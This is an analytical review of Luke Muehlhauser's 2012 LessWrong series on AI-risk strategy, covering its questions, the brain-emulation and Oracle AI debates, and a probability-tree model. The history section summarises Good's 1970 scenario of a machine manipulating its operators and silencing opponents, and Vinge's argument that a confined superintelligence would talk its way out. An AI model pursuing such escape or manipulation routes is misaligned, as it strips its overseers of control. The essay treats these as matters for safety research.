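# Luke Muehlhauser's "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis" (2012)

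## What the series set out to do and how it framed the problem

*AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis* is a series of blog posts about what people should do if they expect very advanced artificial intelligence to determine humanity's future. Luke Muehlhauser began it in March 2012 on LessWrong, a group blog about rational thinking, and wrote five posts in five weeks and a sixth in September 2013. He named interventions and asked many questions about them but assessed very little.

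Muehlhauser had become executive director of the Singularity Institute in November 2011. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded this nonprofit in 2000 to work on AI risk. Texts from the period abbreviate its name as SIAI or SI, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The other main centre of such work was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both worked on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

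The institute's central worry was what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the idea to Good's 1965 proposal that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Each improvement would help them find the next, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Later writers called this the Singularity. The passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI is the takeoff, and a fast one is a hard takeoff. A superhuman AI with goals that are good for humanity is a Friendly AI (FAI), and one without them is an unfriendly AI (uFAI). AGI, for artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

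Under its new director, the organisation had just published its first strategic plan and begun issuing monthly progress reports. It had more peer-reviewed papers forthcoming in 2012 than it had published from 2001 to 2011. It had much less to show in strategic research, the study of which actions would most improve the outcome of advanced AI, as opposed to technical work on building it safely. (People at FHI came to use a broader word, macrostrategy, for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-run future.) A reader commenting on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, part of the report on a workshop that followed the institute's 2011 conference, wondered why LessWrong had so little discussion of strategy. The reply was that researchers at the two institutes had spent thousands of hours discussing it but published almost none of the results.

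The series was an attempt to do that work in public. Its posts, with their dates, are:

- 4 March 2012: the introduction, which doubles as a table of contents.
- 21 March 2012: "Humanity's Efforts So Far", a narrative history.
- 31 March 2012: "A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments", a dated list of ideas up to 1993.
- 1 April 2012: "Questions We Want Answered", a list of research questions.
- 7 April 2012: "Strategic Analysis Via Probability Tree", a sketch of a model.
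- 27 September 2013: "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI", on whether smarter humans should come first.

Muehlhauser posted the series on LessWrong's discussion board, which carried posts not promoted to the site's front page. He also set up a form for anonymous feedback that only he would read, and he kept revising. The current introduction, whose table of contents still ends in an ellipsis, cites papers from 2013 and lists the September 2013 post, so it is not quite the text that readers saw in March 2012.

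### The question and its premises

Muehlhauser opens the introduction by asking the reader to suppose that humanity faces both a risk of extinction from AI and an opportunity to shape an "AI-built utopia". He then asks what people should do in that case, and takes a more specific version of the question from Wei Dai, a frequent LessWrong contributor: "In what direction should we nudge the future", to make a good intelligence explosion as likely and as valuable as possible?

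In this wording, "nudge" implies a small group with marginal influence. Because the wording pairs extinction with utopia, an action can be worth taking if it raises the odds of utopia, even if it does nothing about any other danger. It also means that simply preventing AI would give up the chance of utopia.

Strategists cannot use trial and error on an intelligence explosion, as people can with policies in most fields, so they have to predict how the technology will develop and how their own actions will affect it. Muehlhauser therefore calls the subject a challenging exercise in applied rationality. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2001, when he warned that humanity might get no second chance with AI.

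The claim that strategy must rest on prediction alone depends on a view about takeoff speed that the introduction does not defend. Muehlhauser lists "How hard will a takeoff be?" among the open questions on the same page. A hard takeoff would allow only one trial and no time to learn from it, but in a gradual one people may see weaker systems go wrong and correct course. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, raised a version of this point in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*. He hoped that the first AGIs would be Oracle AIs, built only to answer questions and kept from acting in the world, because researchers could use them for experiments in a takeoff of medium speed.

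He gives four examples of interventions whose expected value the discussion should clarify:

- **Raising awareness of safety concerns.** The institute already did this through its annual Singularity Summit, its writing and its contacts with AGI researchers.
- **Forming a Friendly AI team.** From 2005 to 2007 Yudkowsky had worked at various times with three collaborators on the mathematics such a team would need. They published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up AGI without matching progress on safety.
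- **Differential technological development.** This means speeding up technologies that lower risk relative to those that raise it.
- **Research on confinement.** The aim here is to keep a powerful AI from affecting the world except through channels that its builders control. Oracle AI is the best-known proposal of this kind.

The introduction adds "and others" without elaborating. It doesn't rank the four or estimate what any of them would cost or achieve.

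The largest omission is the case for the risk itself. The series doesn't argue that machines could improve themselves explosively, or that their goals would be dangerous by default. It refers doubtful readers to a paper by Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon, one by Yudkowsky and one by the philosopher David Chalmers. That is reasonable for a series on strategy, but the value of almost any intervention depends on how likely the danger is and when it will come, and a reader who has merely "bought the argument" has settled neither question.

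A commenter called XiXiDu also objected to the framing, arguing that extinction is not the worst outcome. An almost friendly AI might keep people alive in misery forever, he wrote, so it might be safer to deliberately build a machine that would leave the universe lifeless. Wei Dai replied that such a machine could also go wrong, for instance by creating other machines that suffer, and that anyone who wanted to minimise suffering across the universe would have to solve many of the same problems as a Friendly AI team. This reply undercuts the proposal but does not address the underlying objection that a choice between extinction and utopia leaves out futures worse than extinction. Muehlhauser answered that he was "not wedded" to Friendly AI and wanted to do whatever was best.

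### Two antecedents from 2011

Muehlhauser borrowed the question from Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), which goes on to answer it. Wei Dai wrote "a positive Singularity" where the introduction now has "intelligence explosion". XiXiDu's comment also gives the question with "Singularity", so Muehlhauser may have changed the word in a later revision. He also left out Wei Dai's explanation that "we" meant the community around the Singularity Institute, FHI and LessWrong, a much smaller group than the "humanity" in the introduction's first sentence.

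Wei Dai had considered other ways to phrase the question. He thought Yudkowsky instinctively preferred "What quest should we embark upon to save the world?", but worried that talk of quests appeals to the part of the mind that wants to impress others. He found "What strategy maximizes expected utility?" too technical to guide intuition.

He argued that humanity will sooner or later want at least one Friendly superintelligence, because without it either an unfriendly one will arise or civilisation will eventually collapse. People can build an AI from scratch, or they can first raise human intelligence, for example through embryo selection, cloning or whole brain emulation (WBE), also called uploading, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. In his view, the choice depends on how hard Friendly AI is and how likely its builders are to produce an unfriendly one by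 accident. He thought the risk of such an accident rises and then falls with the builders' intelligence, because people who aren't smart enough can't build a superintelligence at all and brilliant people would avoid the mistake. Humans seemed to him "at best just barely smart enough" to build an unfriendly AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the same intelligence were enough to build a friendly one. He therefore leaned towards making geniuses first and trying to delay AI in the meantime.

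In the thread under *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, Yudkowsky had earlier argued for the opposite course. He reasoned that work on Friendly AI does no harm if AI turns out to be much harder than enhancing people, and that waiting could be fatal if AI turns out to be easier. A commenter pointed out that he had missed a case. If unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder, then work on Friendly AI draws resources away from enhancement and makes disaster more likely. Nobody in the thread had evidence on the relative difficulties. Wei Dai conceded that the issue came down to widely differing intuitions, with no good formal tools for reconciling them. Muehlhauser took up Wei Dai's question but left it open, and he did not return to the choice between smarter people and AI until the September 2013 post.

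The other antecedent was Muehlhauser's own *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), which listed open problems for researchers who wanted to help, under three headings: safe AI architectures, safe AI goals, and strategy. The 2012 introduction repeats the strategy questions nearly word for word, but the 2011 article also explains each one in a few sentences. On differential technological development, for example, he gives vaccines as an obvious thing to hasten and brain emulation as a hard case, because uploaded humans might solve the problems of Friendly AI, but research towards them might first yield a dangerous AI modelled on the brain. On confinement, he repeats Chalmers's point that an AI with no effect on people is also of no use to them.

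*So You Want to Save the World* also shows why Muehlhauser thought strategy needed its own treatment. "Our intervention priorities are unclear", he wrote. For example, if the goal is the most research progress over ten years, should the community start research now, or spend seven years raising money and improving people's reasoning, then hire more and better researchers for the remaining three? He did not know, and the answer would immediately change what his institute did.

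### The history posts

Muehlhauser spent two posts on the past before taking up strategy questions. In "Humanity's Efforts So Far" he said he would only bring everyone "up to speed" and would not tackle any of those questions directly.

Muehlhauser's history starts in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who feared that people were creating their own successors. It also covers science fiction, including Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots destroy the human race, and Isaac Asimov's stories in which well-meant rules for robots go wrong. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, suggested how this could happen, writing in 1959 that a capable enough machine could design a better one. In 1970 he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he called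 for an association to do so. Muehlhauser reckons that nobody founded one until 1991 at the earliest.

Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer science professor, popularised Good's idea in 1993. Discussion moved to mailing lists in the 1990s, and one of them, extropians, brought together many of the people who later worked on AI risk. Academics who studied how to make less powerful machines behave ethically produced a separate literature, and the two groups hardly read each other's work.

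Muehlhauser then narrows the account to three men. Yudkowsky gets by far the most space, for which Muehlhauser apologises, since the two worked together. He calls Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) "both frustrating and brilliant". It invented its own vocabulary and cited almost nobody, but it addressed self-improving AI and hard takeoff when the machine ethics literature did not. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky and expected a slower intelligence explosion. He saw conflict between humans and machines as another case of the friction between generations that rapid change worsens. Bostrom had argued in 1997 for a kind of philosophy that aims at prediction, with superintelligence as one of its subjects, and was now writing a book on superintelligence.

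The post closes with an inventory of what people had done about AI risk by 2012:

| Heading | What Muehlhauser counted |
|---|---|
| Talk | Hundreds of thousands of hours of discussion, online and in person |
| Organisation | Mailing lists, the Singularity Institute, FHI and a sister programme at Oxford |
| Resources | Some wealthy people and thousands of others willing to pay for work on the problem |
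| Outreach | Publications, talks and media work; contact with AGI researchers, people of influence and philanthropists |
| Research | Mostly attempts to get clear about the problem, with some technical work on decision theory and AI goals |

Nearly everything in the table is an input. Muehlhauser does report that some AGI researchers had come to take safety "quite seriously", but gives no number, and he admits that most of the known research problems were not yet well defined. This is a candid but rather thin baseline for a strategic analysis.

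Muehlhauser's timeline covers much of the same material, organized by idea. Each of its thirteen dated entries marks a new argument about AI as a potential catastrophe. He left out works that only discuss whether AI is possible or when it will arrive. He stopped at 1993 because new ideas came much faster after that. He said he might extend the timeline, but the table of contents lists no sequel.

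For example, the entry for 1970 covers Good's explanation of why keeping a hand on the power switch, as some people had suggested, might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. It would never need to resist by force, because people would keep taking advice that looked reasonable. Good concluded that people have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

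In another entry, for 1966, a writer named Cade describes an arms race. He argued that any nation that paid for a superhuman machine would want to use it for national policy. Its leaders would get poor advice if they restricted the machine's information, and would in effect hand the country over to it if they did not. But a nation guided by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so someone would eventually build one. The final entry is Vinge's 1993 argument against physical confinement. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and over some years of thinking the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that led to release.

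### Was the history worth writing?

On 1 April 2012, Wei Dai told Muehlhauser that the timeline was probably not worth his time, because knowing who first had an idea does little to show what people should do now. Muehlhauser replied the same day that assistants had done most of the work, and he gave two reasons for doing it. An accurate picture of how many people had developed these ideas would reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help in judging how often people reach such conclusions independently. There had also been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature that he had not seen elsewhere, though he found none.

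Some evidence supports the first reason. One reader of the earlier history post said, half-jokingly, that it had reduced his hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 percent. Others had the opposite reaction. One laughed aloud at a major heading that read "Eliezer Yudkowsky", and another compared the tone to a high school history textbook. A third objected to Muehlhauser describing some of the community's decision theory as among the "most advanced" work anywhere, and the wording is now "most interesting".

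Muehlhauser conceded the second reason, perhaps too quickly. The old arguments were already familiar, but several bear directly on the interventions he had named. Vinge's prisoner is an objection to confinement, and Good's power switch extends that objection to any control that relies on human operators. Cade's dilemma is an argument against plans to hold AI back. Muehlhauser listed these entries by date and never matched them to the options in his introduction. Doing so would have answered Wei Dai better than the remark about hero worship did.

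Another complaint in the comments on the timeline was that Muehlhauser had picked only people who believed in the danger and ignored the many qualified sceptics. He asked who had criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion before 1993, and nobody named anyone. The selection still affects how one reads the timeline, which records when an argument first appeared, sometimes in a novel, but not whether the argument is sound.

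LessWrong's readers liked the history more than Wei Dai did. The two history posts have 56 and 35 votes' worth of points on the site, compared with 20 for the probability tree and 12 each for the introduction and the questions. As a by-product of the work, Muehlhauser had gathered old messages from the extropians list. Wei Dai posted a copy of that archive that search engines could index, a week after he raised his objection.

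The timeline remained useful as a reference. An online reading group on Bostrom's book linked to it in 2014, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, hosts a copy printed on 31 May 2016. The LessWrong wiki's article on the history of AI risk draws on the series, loosely in places. It dates the first explicit statement of the risk to Good in 1970, although Muehlhauser had quoted a 1959 remark by Good about a possible "extermination of the human race".

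## The questions and interventions it listed

The introduction named four interventions in passing. Three posts later, in *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered*, Muehlhauser set out what he would need to know to choose among them. The post has 25 numbered questions in no particular order, and 17 of them are a single sentence. Grouped by subject and shortened, they are:

| Subject | Questions, with Muehlhauser's numbers |
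|---|---|
| Forecasting and takeoff | How to predict technology (1); how to model the economics of brain emulations and self-improving systems (12); how far neuroscience feeds into AI rather than brain emulation (15); how hard a takeoff will be (20) |
| Choosing among interventions | Which technologies to speed up (2); how to make an AI arms race less likely (4); which interventions to put first (7); how donors can reduce existential risk most cheaply (9); how AI compares with other existential risks (10); how hard it is to stabilise the world so that work on Friendly AI can go slowly (19) |
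| People, money and institutions | How to raise the "sanity waterline" (5); how to attract funding and research (6); how to deal with governments and companies (8); how to be sure a Friendly AI team is altruistic (13); what to spend on its security (17); how to recruit talent (18) |
| Technical routes | Which problems people must solve and which an AI can (11); how hard Friendly AI is (14); how to make uploads without producing brain-inspired AI (16); which kinds of Oracle AI are safe and feasible (22); how much to worry about "metacomputational hazards" (23) |
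| Secrecy | Which open problems are safe to discuss (3) |
| Method | What strategy is worth compared with direct technical progress (21); how to get better at answering strategy questions (24); how other fields answer them (25) |

The "sanity waterline" is LessWrong's name for the general level of rationality in a population. Metacomputational hazards are dangers from what an AI computes. For example, an AI that models people in great detail might create conscious beings inside the model, so its builders would want a test showing that a given computation is not a person. An oracle AI might also give a prediction that comes true only because people heard it.

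Muehlhauser answers none of the 25 questions, but he breaks a few of them into parts. On takeoff, he asks how much intelligence depends on algorithms and how much on content, meaning accumulated knowledge. If algorithms matter most, one insight could make a machine much more intelligent in a short time, whereas if content matters most, the machine has to build up its knowledge piece by piece. He also asks how much a takeoff would depend on slow experiments in the physical world, because even a machine that thinks very fast has to wait for those. On forecasting, he suggests studying old technological predictions to see what kinds of people made accurate ones, and in what circumstances.

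### Where the questions came from

The first 13 questions come from his 2011 article *So You Want to Save the World*. Participants in a workshop after the institute's 2011 conference supplied numbers 14 to 22. Number 23 is new. Wei Dai proposed the last two in the comments on the introduction. He wondered whether some people should specialise in finding strategic insights and others in keeping track of the whole picture, so that those who set the strategy would not overvalue their own insights. He also asked whether there was a science or art of strategy that the community could copy.

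The introduction also has a list of 25, but three of its workshop questions are missing from the later post. They asked whether Friendly AI research could take place on a seastead (a floating settlement outside any country's control), whether environmentalists could come to care about existential risk, and whether there is such a thing as bad publicity. Muehlhauser gave no reason for dropping them. Stuart Armstrong had already answered all three in the comments. He wrote that if governments cared enough about AI for the location of research to matter, the effort to make people take AI seriously would already have made tremendous progress. He thought that environmentalists would be hard to win over to AI risk, and that publicity is bad if it makes the subject seem fit only for cranks.

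Muehlhauser also changed the question about Oracle AI. In the introduction he asked only how feasible it is, and in the later post he asked whether any kind is both feasible and safe.

Muehlhauser asked readers to pick the three to five questions on which LessWrong could most easily make progress. Three people did so in the comments on *AI Risk & Opportunity*. One chose 14, 16 and 25, another chose 3, 11, 22 and 23, and the third chose 5, 7, 9, 18 and 24. No question appeared on more than one list. The third reader also said that few people were answering and suggested a poll.

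The lack of agreement is unsurprising, since many of the answers depend on each other and the list does not show how. One commenter thought raising the sanity waterline would be a waste of time because AI would arrive first, and wanted to focus on the researchers who might accidentally build a dangerous machine. Another expected no AI of any kind for 40 years, and so favoured raising the waterline so that the next generation of researchers would grow up in a more rational culture. Their answers to question 5 differed because of their answers to question 1. A third commenter asked how the community had decided to spend years writing about rationality, and to found an organisation to teach it, if the answer to question 5 was unknown. Nobody replied, although the same point applies to much of the list, because the institute was already acting without knowing the answers.

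### Should anyone speed up brain emulation?

Questions 2 and 16 are about whether to push for whole brain emulation. Muehlhauser and Salamon applied the principle of differential development to intellectual progress in general, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. The principle is useful only to someone who knows whether a technology lowers or raises risk, and brain emulation could do either.

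The case for emulation is that an emulated person would start with human values, so nobody would have to work out how to program them in. Emulated researchers could also run much faster than biological ones. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular who worked on the theory of Friendly AI, estimated that people had perhaps 50 to 80 years to solve the problem before emulation arrived. A group that dominated the technology could in theory spend thousands of subjective years on the problem.

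The case against trying to copy human brains is that the research might first produce neuromorphic AI, as Muehlhauser warned in 2011. Such AI borrows the brain's methods but need not share any human's values. To copy a brain, scientists have to learn how its parts work, and AI developers can use that knowledge long before anyone can copy a whole person.

Participants in the 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 percent if AI built from scratch came first. Their best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate emulation, because they thought doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and they wanted more time. A reader of the workshop's report pointed out that this was also an argument against accelerating AI built from scratch, and was told that it was.

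Researchers at both institutes tentatively agreed that it would be better for emulation to arrive before AI, but that isn't necessarily a reason to fund it. Money spent on brain scanning might not change which technology comes first, and might only make neuromorphic AI arrive earlier. The funding decision therefore depends largely on question 15, about where the results of neuroscience end up. One researcher who had studied the issue added that some preparations take longer than others. The theory of safe AI might be impossible to rush, or the institutions to govern emulations might take decades to build. He also thought early effort was most valuable when directed at whichever danger would give the least warning, because many other people would work on a danger they could see coming.

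A commenter on the questions post suggested that the builders of an upload could confine it, forbid it to alter its own brain and run it no faster than a biological brain. If it turned into something inhuman, they could switch it off, improve the scanning and try again. This might deal with a faulty upload, but it would not stop other developers from using the same neuroscience.

The disagreement has continued. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, an attempt at emulation may yield neuromorphic AI instead, which would probably be bad. On the other side, the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) considered whether researchers could speed up emulation enough to produce human-derived minds before unsafe AI arrives. It did so because many people had come to expect AGI soon. Critics answer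 that a programme that gets most of the way and then stalls does only harm, and that emulation is so hard that this is likely. Using machine learning to fill gaps in knowledge of the brain also makes the product less human. Short timelines make emulation more attractive but also less likely to be ready in time.

### What is safe to discuss?

Question 3 is whether research on AI risk could be dangerous. Muehlhauser's examples include decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and strategic questions about government intervention. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* he wrote that much of the institute's technical agenda should stay secret. Armstrong looked at what was already published and saw little advantage in restricting most topics.

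Wei Dai had done well-known work on decision theory and worried that it would help the builders of unfriendly AI as much as anyone. He said in the comments on the introduction that he was having trouble getting even himself to stop working on it. He also did not think researchers could keep to the safe topics, because work on what humans want leads to decision theory, which leads to further problems that any AI builder would like to solve. Muehlhauser replied that he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points, and that Yudkowsky was "pretty set on" a small closed team. When Wei Dai asked why the institute was then encouraging its associates to publish, Muehlhauser said that openness had benefits too and that he hoped to discuss the matter later in the series, but the series never reached it.

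Nesov defended open research, at least for the time being. He thought a closed project would probably never get started without an open one to develop the basic theory and attract mathematicians. He put the chance that nobody would ever solve Friendly AI at about 95 percent if people worked on it before brain emulation, and 97 percent if they waited. Wei Dai thought early work would damage the prospects of other routes, such as smarter humans. Nesov meant the two-point difference to be the net gain after such damage, but he did not say how he arrived at it.

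### The argument over Oracle AI

The only sustained comparison of interventions connected with the series was in the same thread. Armstrong had gone through the introduction's list and answered nearly every question in a sentence or two. For example, he suggested reducing the risk of an arms race by having AI companies own shares in each other and having funders reward the publication of interim results. He doubted that anyone could stop the construction of dangerous AIs, and preferred offering developers useful tools rather than "solely nagging them all the time".

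His main recommendations were brain emulation and a serious effort to find out whether Oracle AI, or an AI designed to have little impact on the world, could work. He thought Friendly AI was unlikely to be ready in time, so people should explore several alternatives. An oracle might help them build a Friendly AI, or its existence might persuade them to take the danger seriously. Brain emulation opened up further options, including having no AI at all. He had not tried very hard to settle his differences with the Singularity Institute, because he thought somebody should explore other routes even if the institute was right.

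Wei Dai objected that an oracle is much closer to an unfriendly AI than to a friendly one. People would still have to solve ethics to build a Friendly AI, and he did not see how an oracle would help. Armstrong explained that he did not want to build oracles, only to make sure that they came before other kinds of AGI. Wei Dai asked why that would matter if unfriendly AIs followed immediately. He argued that once the knowledge spread, someone would fail to contain an oracle or would deliberately turn it into a machine that acts on its own.

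Armstrong answered that for a time people would know superintelligence was possible and still be alive to do something about it. They could run experiments, whereas the builders of a Friendly AI would have to get the theory right without testing it. He saw no drawback in persuading a dangerous project to build an oracle instead. Wei Dai objected that it might be better to persuade the project not to build an AGI at all. He also thought researchers who needed experiments could build limited systems, avoiding the danger of a machine that can answer any question.

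Armstrong said that getting AGI researchers to admit there might be safety issues was over 90 percent of the battle. Nesov objected that this would do no good if the safety issues they came to believe in were ones they could deal with by following the oracle guidelines. That belief might be worse than ignorance, because the problem would seem solved.

Later events partly support both sides. The chatbots of the early 2020s mostly answered questions, and within a few years their makers had turned them into agents that act on computers, much as Wei Dai feared. But these systems were far from superintelligent when they appeared, and researchers used them for experiments on AI safety, as Armstrong had hoped.

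#### "Implementable" and "works"

Nesov also questioned the premise, asking who at the Singularity Institute thought Friendly AI was *likely* to be ready in time. He didn't, but he thought the alternatives were no more promising. Armstrong replied that other methods were less likely to work but more likely to be "implementable". Nesov could not see how a method with a lower chance of working could have a higher expected value.

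They were using "work" for different things. Armstrong meant the chance that a finished design would do what its builders hoped. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky both agreed that a design was the way to build a Friendly AI, he would expect it to succeed, but he did not expect them ever to agree on one. They were more likely to agree on a design for an oracle, though that oracle was less likely to be safe. Nesov meant the chance of success overall, which is

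P(success) = P(finished in time) × P(safe, if finished).

Suppose, for illustration, that Friendly AI has a 2 percent chance of being ready and, if ready, a 90 percent chance of being safe. Its chance of being both is 1.8 percent. An oracle with a 20 percent chance of being ready and, if ready, a 30 percent chance of being safe has a 6 percent chance of being both, so Armstrong's position is coherent.

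The formula still leaves out Wei Dai's objection that a working Friendly AI would end the problem, while a safe oracle would have to lead to something else. Including it requires a third factor, the probability that a safe oracle leads to a lasting good outcome. With the numbers above, the oracle is the better bet only if that probability is more than 30 percent. The formula also leaves out the harm from failure, which may be small for a Friendly AI project that never finishes but could be catastrophic for an unsafe oracle. Neither man gave figures for any of this.

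Nesov was right that few people in the thread expected Friendly AI to be ready in time, and the institute eventually gave up its plan to build one. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later essay, attributes this mainly to new evidence of how hard the technical problem is, but argues that there were already good enough arguments against the plan without it.

#### FHI's estimate

Wei Dai asked why Armstrong's colleagues at FHI were less worried about AI than he was. Armstrong said they did not accept that an AI would inevitably improve itself explosively and take over. They had estimated the probabilities of a chain of conditional statements: that AI is possible this century, that it would then improve explosively, that this would end in doom, and so on. Each estimate was between 20 and 80 percent, and he thought the product was between 10 and 20 percent. AI was still among the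 top risks on FHI's list, along with nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, pandemics and social collapse.

This estimate bears on question 10 and is one of the few numbers in the discussion, but it is a recollection, and Armstrong could not find the original figures. The result also depends heavily on those figures. Multiplying three steps at 50 percent each gives 12.5 percent, while three at 20 percent give less than 1 percent and three at 80 percent give 51 percent. Armstrong himself did not treat the estimate as decisive. He suspected that his greater worry was partly an anchoring effect, since he and FHI's staff had come to the subject by different paths, and he concluded that AI was less risky than it seemed to him.

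## The probability tree and its limits

Six days after listing his questions, Muehlhauser sketched a probability tree in his next post as a way to answer them. It is the only analytic method in the series. Like the estimate Armstrong recalled from FHI, a tree multiplies conditional probabilities, but it also includes the other possible outcomes. Muehlhauser mentioned one alternative, morphological analysis, in which the analyst lists the main features of a situation and the forms each could take, then rules out combinations that conflict. He thought it could model the situation in more detail, but he chose the simpler probability tree.

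### How the tree works

A circle in the tree is a chance node, where something uncertain is settled. The lines leaving it are branches, one for each possible outcome, and each has a probability. A triangle is a terminal node, where a path ends. It has a utility, a number for how good or bad that ending is. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its ending. Multiplying each ending's probability by its utility and adding the products gives the tree's expected utility.

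Muehlhauser's first tree asks which of five transformative events comes first:

| Event | Meaning in the tree | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| FAI | Friendly AI | .01 |
| uFAI | Unfriendly AI | .52 |
| WBE | Whole brain emulation | .07 |
| Doom | Catastrophe before any of the three technologies arrives | .35 |
| Other | None of the above | .05 |

Muehlhauser meant the events to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so the probabilities sum to 1. He offered the numbers only as an illustration. If AI comes before the other events, the tree implies about a 2 percent chance that it is friendly (.01/(.01 + .52)), much lower than the 2011 workshop's 14 percent.

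Muehlhauser assigned a utility only to Doom, which he set at 0. The other four events lead to chance nodes that he left open. Until someone fills in those branches and assigns utilities to their endings, no one can use the tree to judge whether an action is worth taking. Setting Doom at 0 also allows for negative utilities, which the futures worse than extinction that worried XiXiDu would need. Muehlhauser acknowledged that someone still had to choose the endings and their utilities, and added that beliefs about multiverses and simulations might complicate the choice.

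He proposed three ways to extend the tree:

- **Downstream.** More branches can follow each of the first events. For example, the arrival of brain emulation could lead to a Friendly AI, an unfriendly one or neither.
- **Upstream.** The tree can start earlier, with a series of events that affect which of the five comes first.
- **Conditioning on an intervention.** The tree can show the probabilities of good and bad outcomes if people meet some shorter-term goal.

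Muehlhauser's example of an intervention is a "private push", in which a non-state actor who cares about safety invests $30 billion or more in brain emulation within 30 years. He thought this actor would perhaps have a small chance of developing brain emulation before any government, uploading Friendly AI researchers and having them solve the problem before anyone built an unfriendly AI.

Muehlhauser wrote that for a tree with hundreds or thousands of nodes, software could change one input at a time and measure the effect on the outcomes. This would show which present actions most improve humanity's chances, according to the model. He did not build such a tree. One reader complained that the post explained how to use these trees and then just stopped.

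### A worked example

The missing step is easy. The following example uses the probabilities in Muehlhauser's first tree, but the other numbers are invented.

Suppose that the future goes well for certain if Friendly AI comes first, with a probability of 40 percent if emulation does, and with a probability of 20 percent under Other. It never goes well after unfriendly AI or Doom. The chance of a good outcome is then

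.01 × 1 + .07 × .4 + .05 × .2 = .048, or 4.8 percent.

Suppose that a $30 billion private push raises emulation's chance of coming first from 7 to 17 percent, entirely at the expense of unfriendly AI. The chance of a good outcome rises by 4 percentage points to 8.8 percent, a gain of about 0.13 points per billion dollars. A $1 billion Friendly AI team that moves 0.2 percentage points of probability from unfriendly to Friendly AI gains 0.2 points per billion, so the team is the better buy.

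The ranking depends on inputs that nobody could measure:

| Assumption | Gain from the push, in points | Points per $1 billion | Better buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.0 | 0.13 | Friendly AI team |
| Emulation ends well 70 percent of the time, not 40 | 7.0 | 0.23 | Private push |
| The push makes emulation only 2 points likelier to come first | 0.8 | 0.03 | Friendly AI team |

The first two rows differ only in how well things go after emulation, and the ranking reverses at 60 percent. The last row reflects the fear that most of the new neuroscience would go into brain-inspired AI. Its assumption is still generous, since such a push could make unfriendly AI more likely.

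With a tree, two people who disagree about the push can find out whether they disagree about emulation's chance of coming first or about what would happen afterwards. They can also see which disagreements don't affect the choice. Anyone who accepts the other numbers and gives emulation less than a 60 percent chance of ending well will prefer the team, whether their figure is 10 percent or 50.

However, gain per dollar is an incomplete guide to spending. A donor who spent $30 billion on thirty Friendly AI teams might not get thirty times the benefit of one team, because the teams would compete for the same few researchers.

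### Objections to the tree

A reader found a mistake in Muehlhauser's third tree, the one with the private push. Its branches had labels such as "FAI | private push", meaning the probability of Friendly AI given that the push happens. The reader pointed out that the probabilities given a push should sum to 1, as should those given no push. He suggested relabelling the numbers as joint probabilities, or giving the push its own probability and then adding the outcomes as branches.

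The difference matters when ranking interventions. Suppose the push in the worked example has only a 1 percent chance of happening. The joint probability of a push and a good outcome is then .01 × .088, or about .0009, while that of no push and a good outcome is .99 × .048, or about .048. Someone who compared those two figures would conclude that the push was disastrous, although it nearly doubles the chance of a good outcome.

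Decision analysts avoid this by treating choices and chance differently. In *One-Off Decisions*, part of an online AI textbook, squares stand for decisions and circles for random events, and each possible decision has its own set of probabilities that sums to 1. Muehlhauser's tree has no squares, so it also blurs the difference between learning that a push has happened and causing one. If somebody spends $30 billion on safe emulation, many people probably already take AI risk seriously, so the world's prospects may be better for reasons unrelated to the money.

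Another reader suggested turning the tree into a graph, so that the same endings would not have to be repeated on every branch. A third objected that people would find it much harder to supply the numbers for a graph. The first replied that it would not have to be harder if the graph is directed and has no loops, because each variable would still need only ordinary conditional probabilities.

Muehlhauser anticipated part of this. He warned that trees become enormous very quickly and said that with more resources he would probably want influence diagrams, in which each variable appears once and arrows show what affects it. A tree of ten yes-or-no events needs up to 1,023 probabilities, while an influence diagram needs no more than 40 if each event depends directly on at most two others.

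A more basic objection, which graphs don't address, is that the tree groups very different things under the same category. One commenter pointed out that a Friendly AI could come out of ordinary AI work, either through a simple insight of its inventor or through something people notice only when they examine a failed program and ask why it destroyed half of itself instead of improving. An attempt to build a Friendly AI could also produce an unfriendly one, of a different kind from those that careless developers would build and with a different probability. If so, the Friendly AI team in the worked example moves probability from one branch to the other but also adds a new way to fail, which needs its own branch.

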